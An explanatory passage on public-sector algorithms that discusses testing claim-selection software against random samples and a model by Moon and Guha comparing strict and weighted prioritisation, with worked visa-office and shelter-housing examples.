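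A good test would mix randomly chosen claims with those the software chose, without telling reviewers which were which. Suppose reviewers find mistakes in 350 of 1,000 claims that the software chose and in 200 of 1,000 random ones. The software is clearly better than chance at finding mistakes, but 650 people had to prove that their claims were right because it chose them. The random claims would also show what the software misses, including underpayments.

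### Who waits when officials are scarce

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when an agency ranks groups of people and has too little for everyone. Under strict ranking, it serves everybody in the top group before moving to the next. In the group where it runs out, each person's chance of being served is

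places left ÷ people in the group

Everyone in a lower group gets nothing. Under the alternative, which they call weighted prioritisation, each group gets a fixed share of the places.

The model is used for resources such as housing, but it also applies to officials' time. Suppose a visa office can decide 100 applications a day and always does the routine ones first. If 70 routine and 60 complex applications arrive, the office decides all the routine ones and 30 of the complex ones, so Arjun, whose application is complex, has a 50% chance of an answer that day. If 10 more routine applications arrive, his chance falls to 33%. Extra complex applications never delay Mei, whose application is routine.

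The office could instead reserve 40 decisions a day for complex cases. Arjun's chance would then be 67%, however many routine applications arrived. Mei's would fall from 100% to 86% on a day with 70 routine applications. Using software to approve routine cases might let the office protect Arjun's chance without making Mei wait, but only if staff spend the time saved on complex cases.

Moon and Guha illustrate their model with data on people in homeless shelters in a large North American city. They imagine that families get priority over single adults and that only 5% of people can get permanent housing. Refugee claimants, who are more likely to be in families, have a 5.5% chance, compared with 4.4% for others. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugee claimants 26% more likely to get housing. If the city instead gives 70% of the places to families and 30% to single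 adults, that figure falls to 13%.

The researchers argue that policymakers tend to notice the small absolute gap, while a person waiting for a home may notice the relative one. The relative gap can change sharply even when the absolute gap stays the same. If one group has a 40% chance and another has 1%, the first is 40 times as likely to be served. If a small budget increase adds one percentage point to both, the first group is only about 20 times as likely to be served, but the absolute gap is still 39 points.

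They describe the relative gaps under strict ranking as potentially explosive when resources are very scarce. The gap in the shelter example is much less extreme. It stays at 26% however few homes there are, as long as only families get them, because it depends on what share of refugee claimants and of others are in families. Extreme gaps appear only when one group is almost absent from the top category.

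A relative gap also does not show that the ranking is unjust. With 468 homes, the weighted scheme would give single adults about 140 homes that would otherwise go to people in families. Someone who thinks children should come first could reasonably accept the larger gap. The weights of 70% and 30% are arbitrary, and the model covers only one round of allocation, with no officials who can make exceptions. As Moon and Guha acknowledge, real programmes could have larger or smaller disparities.

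Fixed shares can also waste capacity, because in the model, places that one group does not need go unused. A visa office that copied this would leave officers idle whenever it had fewer than 40 complex applications, so it should let them help with routine ones once the complex queue is empty. But if 130 applications arrive each day and the office can decide only 100, the backlog will grow by 30 a day whether Mei or Arjun goes first.
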